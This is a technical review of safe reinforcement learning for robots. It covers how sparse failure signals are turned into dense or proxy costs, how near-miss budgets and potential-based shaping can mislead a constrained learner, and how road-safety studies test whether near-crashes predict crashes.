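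In a small test closer to the problem of a falling robot, a person watched 100 runs per seed and marked whether the half-cheetah fell within 150 steps. After training, the half-cheetah stayed up in 67% of test runs with TraCeS, compared with 50% and 33% with the two other methods. Each method had 30 test runs, so TraCeS's lead over the second-best method, 20 successes to 15, could be due to chance.

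### Spreading a stop signal over earlier steps

*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* uses recorded runs that a person or monitor stopped at the first violation. Its method, RCI, spreads the resulting cost of 1 over the run without changing the total. RCI adapts an idea that Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) developed for delayed rewards in *RUDDER*.

A sequence model predicts a run's total cost from the steps so far. Each step's new cost is the change in that prediction, and the last step also includes a correction that makes the total equal the run's label, which is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Suppose the predictions after three steps are 0.05, 0.45 and 0.80, and the run ends in a collision. The costs are then 0.05, 0.40 and 0.55, where the last is the increase of 0.35 plus a correction of 0.20. If the robot instead gets through safely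 and the last prediction is 0.10, the costs are 0.05, 0.40 and −0.45. The negative cost at the end cancels the 0.45 from the first two steps.

The total cost is still 1 for every run with a violation and 0 for every other run. J_c, the average of this total over a policy's runs, is therefore unchanged for every policy, so the same policies satisfy J_c ≤ d. The reward is also unchanged, so the best of these policies is still the best. For any λ, the policy that maximizes J_r − λJ_c also stays the same.

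### When the redistribution is inexact

The proof holds even if the sequence model is poor, because the final correction always restores the total. Without the correction, a model whose costs add up to only 0.8 for each collision would make a policy that collides in 1.2% of runs appear to collide in 0.96%, which is within a budget of 0.01. Once the total is corrected, the model's errors only put costs on the wrong steps.

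Redistribution can still leave all the cost on the last step, where it started. The training loss compares the label only with the model's prediction for the complete run. In the driving data, the last state of an unsafe run already shows another vehicle too close, so the model can fit every label without predicting a violation any earlier. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this problem "explaining away". For redistribution by differences, they require the model to predict the final total at every step. In the sample drives in RCI's paper, some cost did move to earlier steps.

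The equality also holds only for undiscounted sums of costs. Suppose RCI moves a cost of 0.4 from the impact to the corner, 50 steps earlier. With γ = 0.99, the cost discounted to the corner rises from 0.24 to 0.40. A safe run incurs 0.4 at the corner, but the later −0.4 offsets only 0.24 of it, so the run has a positive discounted cost. A policy that met a discounted budget before the redistribution can therefore exceed it afterwards. RCI's paper defines the cost with a discount but proves the result for undiscounted sums.

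Training a critic on the new costs can introduce another error. The cost of a step depends on the run so far, but an ordinary critic receives only the current state and action, so it averages over the different histories in the recorded data. For another policy, those averages may not add up to the true collision probability. TraCeS reduces this problem by giving its critic the summary of the run.

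### Driving and reaching with recorded failures

RCI was tested in simulated highway driving and with a robot arm that had to reach a target without entering a spherical hazard. Each dataset had 5,000 episodes. For the main driving comparison, half the episodes came from a policy trained only for reward and half from random actions. A drive counted as unsafe when the car came within a set distance of another vehicle.

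In both tasks, RCI had fewer violations than a learner with the original sparse label. The paper reports a roughly fivefold overall reduction but doesn't name the baseline. The driving return didn't differ significantly from an unconstrained learner's (p = 0.35), but a test on a handful of trained policies could miss a moderate loss. The advantage in violations persisted when the stop labels were up to 15 steps early or late, and when 20% of the runs had the wrong label.

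The result depends on choosing a suitable budget. With a strict budget, the simulated car avoided other vehicles by leaving the highway. Each method produced 15 policies, three for each of five budgets, and the comparison uses each method's policy with the fewest violations. On a physical robot, finding that policy could require test runs that cause more collisions.

### Labels on segments

In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) split each run into segments and ask an evaluator whether a segment contains an unsafe state. Their method, reinforcement learning from safety feedback (RLSF), gives every state the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier on these labels. Training was unstable on long segments when they instead fit the product of the states' safety probabilities directly, as TraCeS does.

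With enough data, the classifier assigns a cost of 1 to any state that appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. Suppose a segment is a whole run and every run starts at the dock. If 60% of the labelled runs contain a collision, the dock gets a cost of 1. A fast corner that leads to a collision in 30% of runs gets a cost of 0. The method is therefore suited to finding unsafe states, but it can miss the risky decisions that lead to them.

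The error is conservative for states the evaluator would call unsafe, since every segment containing one is labeled unsafe. But some safe states also receive a cost, and this mistake can reinforce itself because the policy avoids those states and collects no new labels that could correct it.

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF with an average of 647 to 7,892 labelled runs per task. In seven benchmark tasks, each segment covered a whole run. In the obstacle tasks, contacts were so brief that each state needed its own label, or about 7.9 million labels in the largest case. In seven of 11 tasks, performance came within about 80% of the best PPO-Lagrangian run with the true cost.

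A script supplied these labels, so the experiments don't show how well people would label the data. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), which learns from judgements about which of two segments is safer, also takes its labels from the benchmark's cost function.

### The first failures are still necessary

None of these methods can learn a useful cost before the first violation. The danger buffer is empty, TraCeS fits every label by setting all its factors to 1, and RCI predicts a total of 0 for every run. The first failures have to come from the robot itself, a simulator or recordings.

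A learned dense cost can change how much the robot learns from each failure. With k = 50, one collision gives the fear model 50 dangerous states, but they are so similar that they carry much less information than 50 separate collisions. RCI provides the most direct evidence of a gain, because its policies learned from the same recorded failures as those trained on the sparse label. TraCeS offers no protection during training, and its paper acknowledges that early exploration can produce unsafe runs.

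### Too many labels of one kind

Once the robot collides in only 1% of its runs, a model that labels every run safe is 99% accurate. A network like the one in TraCeS can also fit the overall collision rate by predicting a 99% chance of no violation for every run. If it spreads the corresponding total cost of 0.01005 evenly over 500 steps, each step costs about 0.00002, whatever the robot does. Every run then exactly meets the budget for κ = 0.99, so the policy gets no training signal to drive differently.

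Training the fear model on equal numbers of safe and dangerous states prevents this but inflates its risk estimates. Oversampling stored failures does the same for a critic. If a state contains no information about danger, the fear model outputs 0.5. Two such steps then add up to the same penalty as an immediate crash, so the penalty could encourage a robot with little reward ahead to crash early.

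Frequent failures also make the classifier hard to train. In their driving tasks, Chirra and colleagues used single states rather than long segments. Early policies were so unsafe that nearly every long segment would have contained a violation, leaving the classifier with almost no safe examples for comparison.

### States that precede a failure without causing it

Suppose the robot takes a corner fast in 20 recorded runs, brakes hard each time and collides in 15. If it never brakes hard in any other run, more runs like these cannot show whether the speed or the braking caused the collisions. A cost learned from them may then discourage braking, as can a cost learned from a single collision.

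The designer can separate the effects of fast cornering and hard braking without further damage by having the robot take the corner slowly but still brake hard. After 20 such runs without a collision, 15 of the 40 runs with hard braking have ended in a collision, compared with 15 of the 20 with fast cornering. The new runs are evidence that hard braking is safe at low speed, so the learner can attribute more of the collision risk to fast cornering.

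More frequent labels help for a similar reason, because they let the learner compare the parts of a run before and after a violation. In TraCeS, with 1,000 labelled runs, labelling every 100 steps instead of every 20 raised the average cost for a two-legged walker from 22.6 to 28.0, above its limit of 25. The paper attributes such increases partly to behaviour that accompanies violations without causing them.

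RCI's paper likewise describes its learned costs as statistical associations that identify risky situations, not necessarily the actions that cause harm. If most collisions happen in the evening, when the workshop is crowded, the model may assign a cost to driving at that time. This is useful if the robot can postpone a delivery, but it doesn't help the robot work out how to drive through the crowd.

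## How a proxy cost misleads the learner

A cost that rises near a shelf or during evening deliveries is only a proxy for the collision rate. A learner that keeps the proxy within budget may still collide too often, or may give up safe and useful behaviour. In one case, a limit on the proxy also limits collisions.

### When a proxy budget also limits the true cost

Suppose the proxy cost c̃ is at least as large as the true cost c at every step. Summing over a run and averaging over runs preserves the inequality, so every policy satisfies

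J_c(π) ≤ J_c̃(π)

and any policy with J_c̃(π) ≤ d also has J_c(π) ≤ d. The hinge cost, which rises from 0 at 40 centimetres from a shelf to 1 at contact, meets this condition if the range sensor is exact. The decrease in distance does not. At 2 metres per second and 25 readings per second, it is only 0.08 on the step that ends in contact, when the true cost is 1.

The budget also excludes safe policies. If the robot drives down a narrow aisle and the hinge is 0.25 for ten steps, the run has a proxy cost of 2.5. A budget of 0.01 rules out this route even if the robot never touches anything. The designer could raise the budget to 3, but the guarantee would then be at most three collisions per run, which is always true because a run can contain only one. The guarantee is therefore informative only for budgets below 1, and many useful routes have a proxy cost above 1.

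Small sensor errors weaken the proxy budget only slightly. If the sensor reads 5 centimetres too far, the hinge is 0.875 at contact, and a proxy budget of 0.01 permits a collision rate of up to 0.0114. Unseen obstacles are worse because the hinge can be 0 at contact. The floor-level scanner misses tabletops, for example, so the proxy budget may put no limit on how often the robot's load hits them. The budget also puts no limit on any type of failure the designer leaves out, such as a load toppling in the middle of an empty floor.

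Adding the hinge to the true cost, instead of using it as a replacement, restores the guarantee for every failure that the bumper registers. The hinge is never negative, so the true cost can't exceed the combined cost. *AutoCost* likewise adds a non-negative cost, which an evolved network outputs, to the true cost. Its learners had zero violations in experiments, but the guarantee doesn't explain this result because they never brought the combined cost down to the budget of 0. Including the true cost also gives no advance warning of a tabletop, since the robot exceeds its budget only after it has hit some.

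Readers can easily mistake a guarantee on the proxy alone for one on collisions. Tomashevskiy proves that the shield for simulated cars keeps the total proximity cost within its budget if a permitted fallback action always exists and the per-step thresholds sum to at most the budget. The theorem doesn't cover collisions, and the shielded cars still had some collisions.

The inequality doesn't have to hold at every step, as long as it holds for the total. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a method that uses a function v of the state as an upper bound on future cost. For a given policy, the conditions amount to

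v(s) ≥ E[c + v(s′)] and v(s₀) ≤ d

where s₀ is the starting state and v is 0 once the run has ended. Applying the first condition repeatedly along a run shows that the expected total cost is at most v(s₀), and so at most d. Take the earlier robot that hits a door frame with probability 0.02 and otherwise reaches a corridor where it collides with probability 0.05. Setting v to 0.08 at the doorway and 0.06 in the corridor works, because 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.06 is 0.0788. The actual risk is 0.069. The function v can be inaccurate as long as it is never too low, but checking that requires knowledge of the risks in every state the robot can reach.

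### A near-miss limit that selects the more dangerous policy

Most proxies don't bound the true cost, but designers use them because they expect fewer near misses to mean fewer collisions. Suppose policy A drives slowly and passes close to shelves, with 6 near misses per run and a collision in 0.1% of runs. Policy B keeps its distance from shelves but rushes around blind corners, with 1 near miss per run and a collision in 1% of runs.

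Policy B meets a limit of 2 near misses per run, but policy A does not. If the robot starts with A, it exceeds the limit by 4 in every run, so the multiplier rises until the learner changes its behaviour. If it ends up at B, the proxy cost has fallen by a factor of six, but collisions have become ten times as frequent. Under a collision budget of 0.005, A would have been acceptable and B would have exceeded the budget.

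The error comes from treating all near misses as equally dangerous. Policy A has 6,000 near misses per collision and policy B has 100. A passes shelves at 0.3 metres per second, a speed at which the robot can stop within 5 centimetres, so a gap of 20 centimetres is harmless. B takes corners at 2 metres per second and needs 2 metres to stop, but the robot's range sensor can't detect obstacles around a corner until it is too late. A better proxy would compare the stopping distance with the visible clear distance ahead. With 1 metre of visible floor before the corner, this proxy would flag B and ignore A's slow passes.

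In Tomashevskiy's results, minimum distance to other vehicles or boundaries appears to rank the policies wrongly. The experiments cover 16 combinations of driving task and traffic conditions. The shield lowered the collision rate in all 16, but the minimum distance also fell in 15. Ranking the policies by minimum distance would therefore have favored the one with more collisions in those 15 cases. The proximity cost ranked them correctly in all 16. These figures may be unreliable, because three of the unshielded policy's four distances in the merging task have the same leading digits as its collision rates (12.31 and 0.1231, for example), which suggests a copying error.

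### Buying collisions with avoided near misses

Including collisions in the cost doesn't help much if they share a budget with near misses, because the learner can offset collisions by avoiding near misses. Suppose a collision costs 1, each near-miss step costs 0.1, and the budget is an average of 0.5 per run. Avoiding ten near-miss steps then offsets one collision, so a policy that has no near-miss steps but collides in half its runs meets the budget just as well as one that has five near-miss steps per run and never collides.

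This combined cost satisfies the upper-bound condition, but that guarantees only that the robot collides in at most half its runs. A lower weight on near misses makes the trade less harmful. If near-miss steps carry an average collision risk of 0.0001, a weight of 0.0001 would be right on average but wrong wherever the risk differs from that average. It would also make the near-miss signal too weak to help the learner much.

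The standard reply is to give each cost its own budget. *CSPO* (2026) states the general form, in which a policy is feasible only if

J_ci(π) ≤ d_i for every cost i

With limits of 0.01 for collisions and 5 for near-miss steps, the policy that collides in half its runs is no longer feasible, however few near misses it has. A Lagrangian learner keeps a separate multiplier for each cost, so the relative weight of the two costs is no longer fixed at ten to one. If collisions exceed their limit while near misses are within theirs, only the collision multiplier rises.

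With separate budgets, the collision multiplier still depends on rare events, so it responds slowly, and the near-miss limit can still rule out policy A unless the designer sets it loosely. Satisfying several constraints at once can also make a learner lose most of its reward. *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained PPO-Lagrangian with several costs on two simulated tasks. The average reward was 1.72 with the standard update and 23.66 with the paper's gradient-shaping method. The costs were similar, at 1.08 and 0.98 respectively on a scale where the limit is 1.

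### Potential-based shaping and the budget it shifts

Potential-based shaping avoids ranking errors by design. The designer chooses a function Φ(s), called the potential, that is high in dangerous states, and trains on

c′ = c + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A step towards danger then adds cost, and a step away refunds it. Over a run of T steps, with discounting, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is

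J′_c(π) = J_c(π) − E[Φ(s₀)] + E[γ^T Φ(s_T)]

If Φ is 0 at the end of every run, the last term is 0. The other extra term depends only on where runs start, which the policy can't influence. So the shaped cost ranks all policies as the true cost does, and for any fixed λ the best policy stays the same.

A budget, however, is a fixed limit on the cost, so the constant matters. Suppose γ is 1, d is 0.05 and the potential at the dock is 0.1. In one run the potential goes from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.8, 0.2 and then 0 on delivery. The added terms are 0.2, 0.5, −0.6 and −0.2, which total −0.1. If the robot instead collides when the potential is 0.8, the added terms are 0.2, 0.5 and −0.8, which also total −0.1, and the true cost of 1 brings the shaped cost to 0.9. With a collision rate of p, the average shaped cost is p − 0.1, so the unadjusted budget of 0.05 allows a collision rate of 15%.

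Lowering the budget by the average starting potential, here to −0.05, corrects this. Every clean run now has a total of −0.1, so this budget is achievable, unlike AutoCost's negative budgets, which were impossible to meet because its true cost can't fall below 0.

The value of Φ at the end of a run can also mislead the learner. If the delivery bench stands against a wall and the designer leaves Φ at 0.3 there, every clean delivery has a shaped cost of 0.2 and exceeds the adjusted budget. The robot could lower its shaped cost by timing out in the middle of the floor. Setting Φ to 0 at the end of every run, including runs that time out, removes this incentive.

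A mismatch in discounting can also make the shaping term reward the robot for staying near a hazard. Suppose the shaping term uses γ = 0.99 but the budget is an undiscounted sum over the episode. A robot parked beside a shelf, where Φ is 0.8, then receives a shaping cost of 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.008 at every step. After 125 steps, these negative costs offset one collision. To prevent this, the shaping term must use the same γ as the budget.

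Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, apply this kind of shaping to costs. They describe each constraint as a finite automaton, a small machine whose current state summarises how close the recent steps have come to a violation. For Safety Gym, it divides the proximity readings into ten levels. The potential of an automaton state is

Φ = (1/2)^(expected steps to a violation / baseline)

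The baseline is the episode length divided by the cost limit, so a 1,000-step episode with the usual limit of 25 has a baseline of 40 steps. Φ is 0.5 when the next violation is 40 steps away on average, and 0.25 when it is 80 steps away. The learner estimates these times from its own runs and updates the estimates only between episodes, so the cancellation holds within each episode. But the potential at the start of an episode changes as the policy improves, so an exact budget correction would have to change with it.

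A starting potential between 0 and 1 matters little when the limit is 25, unless a large scaling factor multiplies it. But it could be the largest term in the constraint for the delivery robot, whose limit is 0.01.

Adding the shaped cost helped modestly in the Safety Gym experiments. It raised reward at a given level of cost only when the penalty on cost was small, so mainly for policies with many violations. Giving the policy the automaton's state as an extra input helped more consistently.

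A designer can also shape only the reward and leave the cost unchanged. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) shapes the reward with a potential built from the task's target and comfort requirements, and keeps safety as constraints. This shaping shifts every policy's reward by the same constant, which changes neither the best policy nor the budget. It helps the robot learn its deliveries faster, but it gives no early warning of a collision.

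### When standing still is the cheapest policy

A crowd can make it impossible to keep a distance-based cost low. At 2.33 people per square metre, with people spread at random, an average of 1.2 people would be within 40 centimetres of the robot. A cost that is 1 whenever anyone is within that distance would be 1 about 69% of the time, whatever the robot did. If moving adds even a little to that cost, a learner far over its budget does best to stop, even though it then delivers nothing. Robotics researchers call this the freezing robot problem.

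In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) add a potential-based term to the reward to try to avoid both freezing and collisions. They train in a simulated arena of 3 by 3 metres with 11 to 16 pedestrians and test with up to 21, the density in the example above. The potential falls as the robot gets farther from the goal and as more people enter two zones around it, an intimate zone and a wider personal one. A scaling factor lowers the penalty for closeness as more people gather nearby, so the penalty doesn't overwhelm the goal when closeness is unavoidable. The weight of the whole shaping term changes linearly over training on a fixed schedule.

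The table gives the share of episodes in which the robot reached its goal without a collision, averaged over five random seeds with 100 episodes each. The optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA) planner computes a collision-free velocity from the exact positions and speeds of everyone in the arena. LSTM-RL is a learned policy with a recurrent network and no shaping.

| Method | 11 pedestrians | 17 pedestrians | 21 pedestrians |
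|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 96.2% | 94.0% | 86.4% |
| Shaping without density scaling | 97.8% | 91.6% | 80.4% |
| No shaping | 95.8% | 92.6% | 79.6% |
| ORCA | 95.2% | 87.8% | 74.8% |
| LSTM-RL | 91.2% | 83.6% | 74.8% |

In every test, the robot stood still in less than 1% of time steps and reached its goal in more than 98% of episodes, while ORCA froze more often as density rose. The shaping made little difference at densities seen in training, but with 21 pedestrians it added 6.8 percentage points, about twice the standard error of that difference. Part of this gain may come from the goal term in the potential, which the version without shaping also lacks.

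The inputs to the policy mattered far more. The full method gives the policy only a fixed number of the nearest pedestrians, and without that cap its success rate with 21 pedestrians dropped to 2.0%. The full method beat two older learned methods, which had success rates of 12.0% and 9.8%, by more than 60 points, but it beat LSTM-RL by only 11.6 points. Zhang and colleagues report the larger advantage as if it applied to learned benchmark methods in general. They did not measure freezing separately for the versions without shaping, so the experiment doesn't show that shaping prevented it.

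The policy also doesn't meet a strict safety limit. Since it almost always reaches its goal, most of the remaining 13.6% of episodes with 21 pedestrians must include a collision. The experiment has no cost budget, and the pedestrians follow a programmed rule. The theorem that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged doesn't strictly apply, because the potential uses the simulator's full state and the policy receives only part of it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the shaping as a training aid.

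### Tasks that require contact

Some tasks require getting close to an object. The delivery robot has to touch its charging dock, and a gripper has to touch the part it picks up. If the robot approaches the dock at 5 centimetres per second, it spends 8 seconds, or 200 control steps, inside a 40-centimetre margin. Each successful docking then adds a cost of 200 under the margin indicator and about 100 under the hinge. With a budget of 5, the robot would learn not to dock and would eventually run out of power.

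Exempting only the dock's contact plate from the cost is safer than switching the cost off everywhere near the dock, because the robot still gets a warning about a person standing there. For a gripper, the designer can exempt a list of permitted pairs, such as fingers and part, and keep the cost for the forearm and the table.

Another option is to penalise only dangerous contact. A time-to-collision limit of 0.8 seconds penalises only the last 4 centimetres of a slow docking, or 20 steps, but penalises an approach at 1 metre per second from 80 centimetres away. A limit on contact force or speed would avoid penalising even those 20 steps. Potential-based shaping also suits docking, because a potential of 0 at the end of the run cancels the whole cost of the approach.

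### Do near misses predict crashes?

The ranking example assumed two convenient policies, so it doesn't show whether real near misses predict real crashes. Road safety researchers, who also have too few crashes to study, have long asked this question. In a naturalistic driving study, participants spend months driving cars fitted with cameras and sensors, and analysts then search the recordings for crashes and near-crashes.

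*Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) analysed the 100-Car study, in which 100 instrumented cars collected data for a year. A crash was any contact that measurably transferred energy, and a near-crash was an event that required a rapid evasive manoeuvre close to the vehicle's limits. The data included 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes.

Drivers with more near-crashes had more crashes. In the fitted model, each additional near-crash multiplied a driver's expected number of crashes by e^0.21, or 1.23. The expected number was 0.10 for a driver with no near-crashes, 0.28 for one with five, and 0.81 for one with ten. This is encouraging for the use of near-crashes as a proxy cost, since comparing policies is much like comparing drivers.

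Adding near-crashes to the crash data also made estimates of risk factors such as drowsiness and distraction more precise. However, the combined data consistently gave smaller effects than crashes alone. That can happen when a factor raises crashes more than near-crashes. If drowsiness quadruples crashes but only doubles near-crashes, and near-crashes are 11 times as common, the combined estimate will be close to 2. Guo and colleagues accept this bias because a factor that looks dangerous in the combined data is probably at least that dangerous. The bias is a bigger problem for a learner, since it would give too small a penalty to the behaviour that most needs correcting.

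Crashes and near-crashes differ most in how the driver reacted. Drivers took evasive action in 95% of near-crashes but only 66% of crashes. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, they reacted in all 377 near-crashes and in 5 of 14 crashes. The difference is partly a matter of definition, because an event without an evasive manoeuvre can't count as a near-crash. Guo and colleagues argue that the reaction determines the outcome but isn't a cause.

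Knipling, in *Naturalistic Driving Events*, rejects that argument because failing to notice a threat and falling asleep are among the main causes of serious crashes. In one set of 915 recorded truck events, only one involved a driver who was asleep, compared with 3.8% of injury and fatal truck crashes. In another study, the risk of such events was 1.9 times as high when drivers were rated less fatigued. A fleet manager who ranked drivers by these events could therefore mistake a sleepy driver for a safe one.

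Knipling also points out that single-vehicle events made up 37 of the 69 crashes in the 100-Car study but only 59 of the 761 near-crashes. Single-vehicle events therefore had 1.6 near-crashes per crash, compared with 22 for all other events. A robot that reduced its conflicts with moving vehicles but hit more fixed objects could lower its near-miss count while crashing more often, like policy B.

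The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Guo and colleagues accept that the ratio of crashes to near-crashes varies with traffic density, road alignment and road surface, and Knipling accepts that a specific event can serve as a proxy for a specific crash, such as hard braking for forward collisions in traffic. Knipling mainly objects to collections that mix different kinds of events. The suggested remedy is to weight the events until their profile matches that of real crashes. For the delivery robot, this means estimating separate near-miss rates for shelves, doorways and people, and checking each rate against collisions of the same kind.

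### An unstable exchange rate

The number of near misses per crash also depends on who defines them.

| Data | Near misses or safety-critical events | Crashes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHRP 2, a large US driving study | about 7,000 | about 2,000 | 3.5 |
| 100-Car study | 761 | 69 | 11 |
| Truck study cited by Knipling | 2,193 | 4 | 548 |
| 30-day road test | 3,374 | 1 | 3,374 |

The first row comes from *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) and the last from *A Method for Vehicle Collision Risk Assessment* (2020), which detected near-crashes from unusual vehicle motion. A ratio based on one crash is very uncertain, but chance can't explain a thousandfold range. *Dynamic road section risk identification model based on connected in-vehicle data* notes that researchers get different numbers of near-crashes from the same recordings because they use different indicators and thresholds.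 Similarly, when a robot designer changes the margin, the number of near misses counted can change too.

Even with one definition of hard braking, its relation to crashes can differ between places. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard-braking events from cars connected to Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes. The study modelled the crash rate on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,500 in Virginia, controlling for road type, ramps and number of lanes. Hard braking was a highly statistically significant predictor of more crashes in both states. But the coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California, so ten times as much hard braking goes with a 70% higher crash rate in Virginia and a 5% higher one in California.

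Li and colleagues suggest that variations in traffic, infrastructure and driving habits may explain the difference. They also note that the braking data come from a single month, September 2025. A designer who calibrated a proxy in one workshop and used it in another could be wrong by a similar factor, even though the proxy would pass a significance test in both.

Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate crash rates without fixing a ratio in advance. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) takes conflicts with a short time to collision, fits a generalised Pareto distribution to how short those times get, and extends the curve to a time of 0, which is a crash. If conflicts are encounters with less than k seconds to collision, the chance that a conflict becomes a crash is

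(1 + ξk/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ is the scale of the distribution and ξ its shape. The paper cites evidence that such methods predict crash frequency better than regression does, and they need no crash records.

The result depends heavily on the shape parameter ξ, which describes the part of the curve with the least data. With k = 1.5 and σ = 0.3, a shape of 0 (taken as a limit) gives 6.7 crashes per 1,000 conflicts, −0.1 gives about one, and −0.2 gives none. The method also assumes that crashes are the extreme end of the same process that produces near misses. *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* used extreme value statistics to look for selection bias in the 100-Car data and found a severe discrepancy involving rear-striking near-crashes.

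Newer work supports some uses of near-crashes as a proxy for crashes. The National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence's *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) rated 2,000 SHRP 2 near-crashes by severity and compared them with crashes and ordinary driving. It concludes that near-crashes are useful for modelling high- and moderate-severity events, but leaves improving their validity for extreme crashes to future research. *A Systematic Review of Traffic Conflict-Based Safety Measures* finds few validation studies and no suitable way to estimate crash risk by severity.

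### What training does to the correlation

These studies observed drivers who were not being trained to have fewer near-crashes. Training changes a constrained learner's behaviour specifically to lower the proxy, and it favours the changes that reduce reward the least, which may not be the ones that prevent collisions.

Suppose the robot has four near misses per run in wide aisles, each with a collision risk of 0.0001, and one at a doorway with a risk of 0.01. Its collision rate is about 0.0104 per run. Moving to the middle of the aisle adds almost no time to a run, while slowing down at the doorway adds a lot. With a limit of one near miss per run, the learner eliminates the near misses in the aisles and keeps the one at the doorway. Near misses fall by 80%, but collisions fall by only 4%, to 0.0100 per run. A designer who assumed that the ratio of collisions to near misses had stayed the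 same would estimate a rate of 0.0021, about a fifth of the true rate.

Before training, near misses could have correlated strongly with collisions, because busy runs would have had more near misses in both places and more collisions. Training removed the harmless near misses and left the dangerous ones, so each remaining near miss is about five times as dangerous as the average one was before.

The proxy was less misleading in Lian and colleagues' experiment with a simulated car at an intersection. It put four of the trained methods in the right order, but a 31% difference in near-miss cost corresponded to a fivefold difference in collisions. The near-miss cost included closing speed and the estimated harm of an impact, which may be why the order was right.

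### Checks during and after training

The first precaution is to log the true cost and the proxy separately, even when the learner trains only on their sum. The sum can fall while collisions rise, as with the shared budget. Quint and colleagues train on a shaped cost but also report Safety Gym's own count of violations, and *AutoCost* selects its candidates by true cost. If the proxy keeps improving after the collision rate has levelled off, further training on it is probably lowering reward without further reducing collisions.

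Comparing several saved policies on both measures can reveal ranking errors, but only with enough test runs. With 100 runs each, policy B would have more recorded collisions than policy A only about 60% of the time, because both often have none. With 1,000 runs each, B would have about 10 collisions on average and A about 1, so B would almost always have more. On a physical robot, those 2,000 runs would cause about 11 collisions, so this comparison is usually better done in a simulator. Policies from different stages of training are more informative than near-identical ones from the end. Even if the measures agree early on, the comparison should be repeated later, since training can change how they relate.

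The proxy's record before each collision is also worth checking. If 4 out of 10 collisions had no preceding near miss, eliminating every collision that the proxy can warn about would still leave 40% of the current rate. The proxy may miss these collisions because the sensors can't detect certain obstacles, such as a tabletop or a glass door, or because the designer forgot a type of failure. A warning also has to come early enough for the robot to stop. At 2 metres per second, the robot crosses a 40-centimetre margin in a fifth of a second but needs 2 metres to stop, so a near miss logged five steps before impact does not show that the proxy works.

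Late in training, the designer can reduce the weight of the shaping term, so that the final policy depends more on the true cost. With potential-based shaping at weight β, the budget has to follow:

d − βE[Φ(s₀)]

In the earlier example, it rises from −0.05 at β = 1 to 0 at β = 0.5 and 0.05 at β = 0. A learner with a replay buffer must also recompute the stored costs, or its critic will train on a mix of costs computed with different weights.

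Reducing an ordinary distance cost is riskier, because it changes which policy is best. With only a binary cost left, the robot is no longer penalised for getting close to the shelves and may drift back towards them. Hao's arms without a potential field, for example, passed the pillars with less than a centimetre to spare. The designer should lower the distance cost's weight in steps and restore it if collisions increase. If the robot needs some clearance on the real floor, where a wheel can slip or someone can move a shelf, the designer should keep that clearance in training as a constraint with its own budget.
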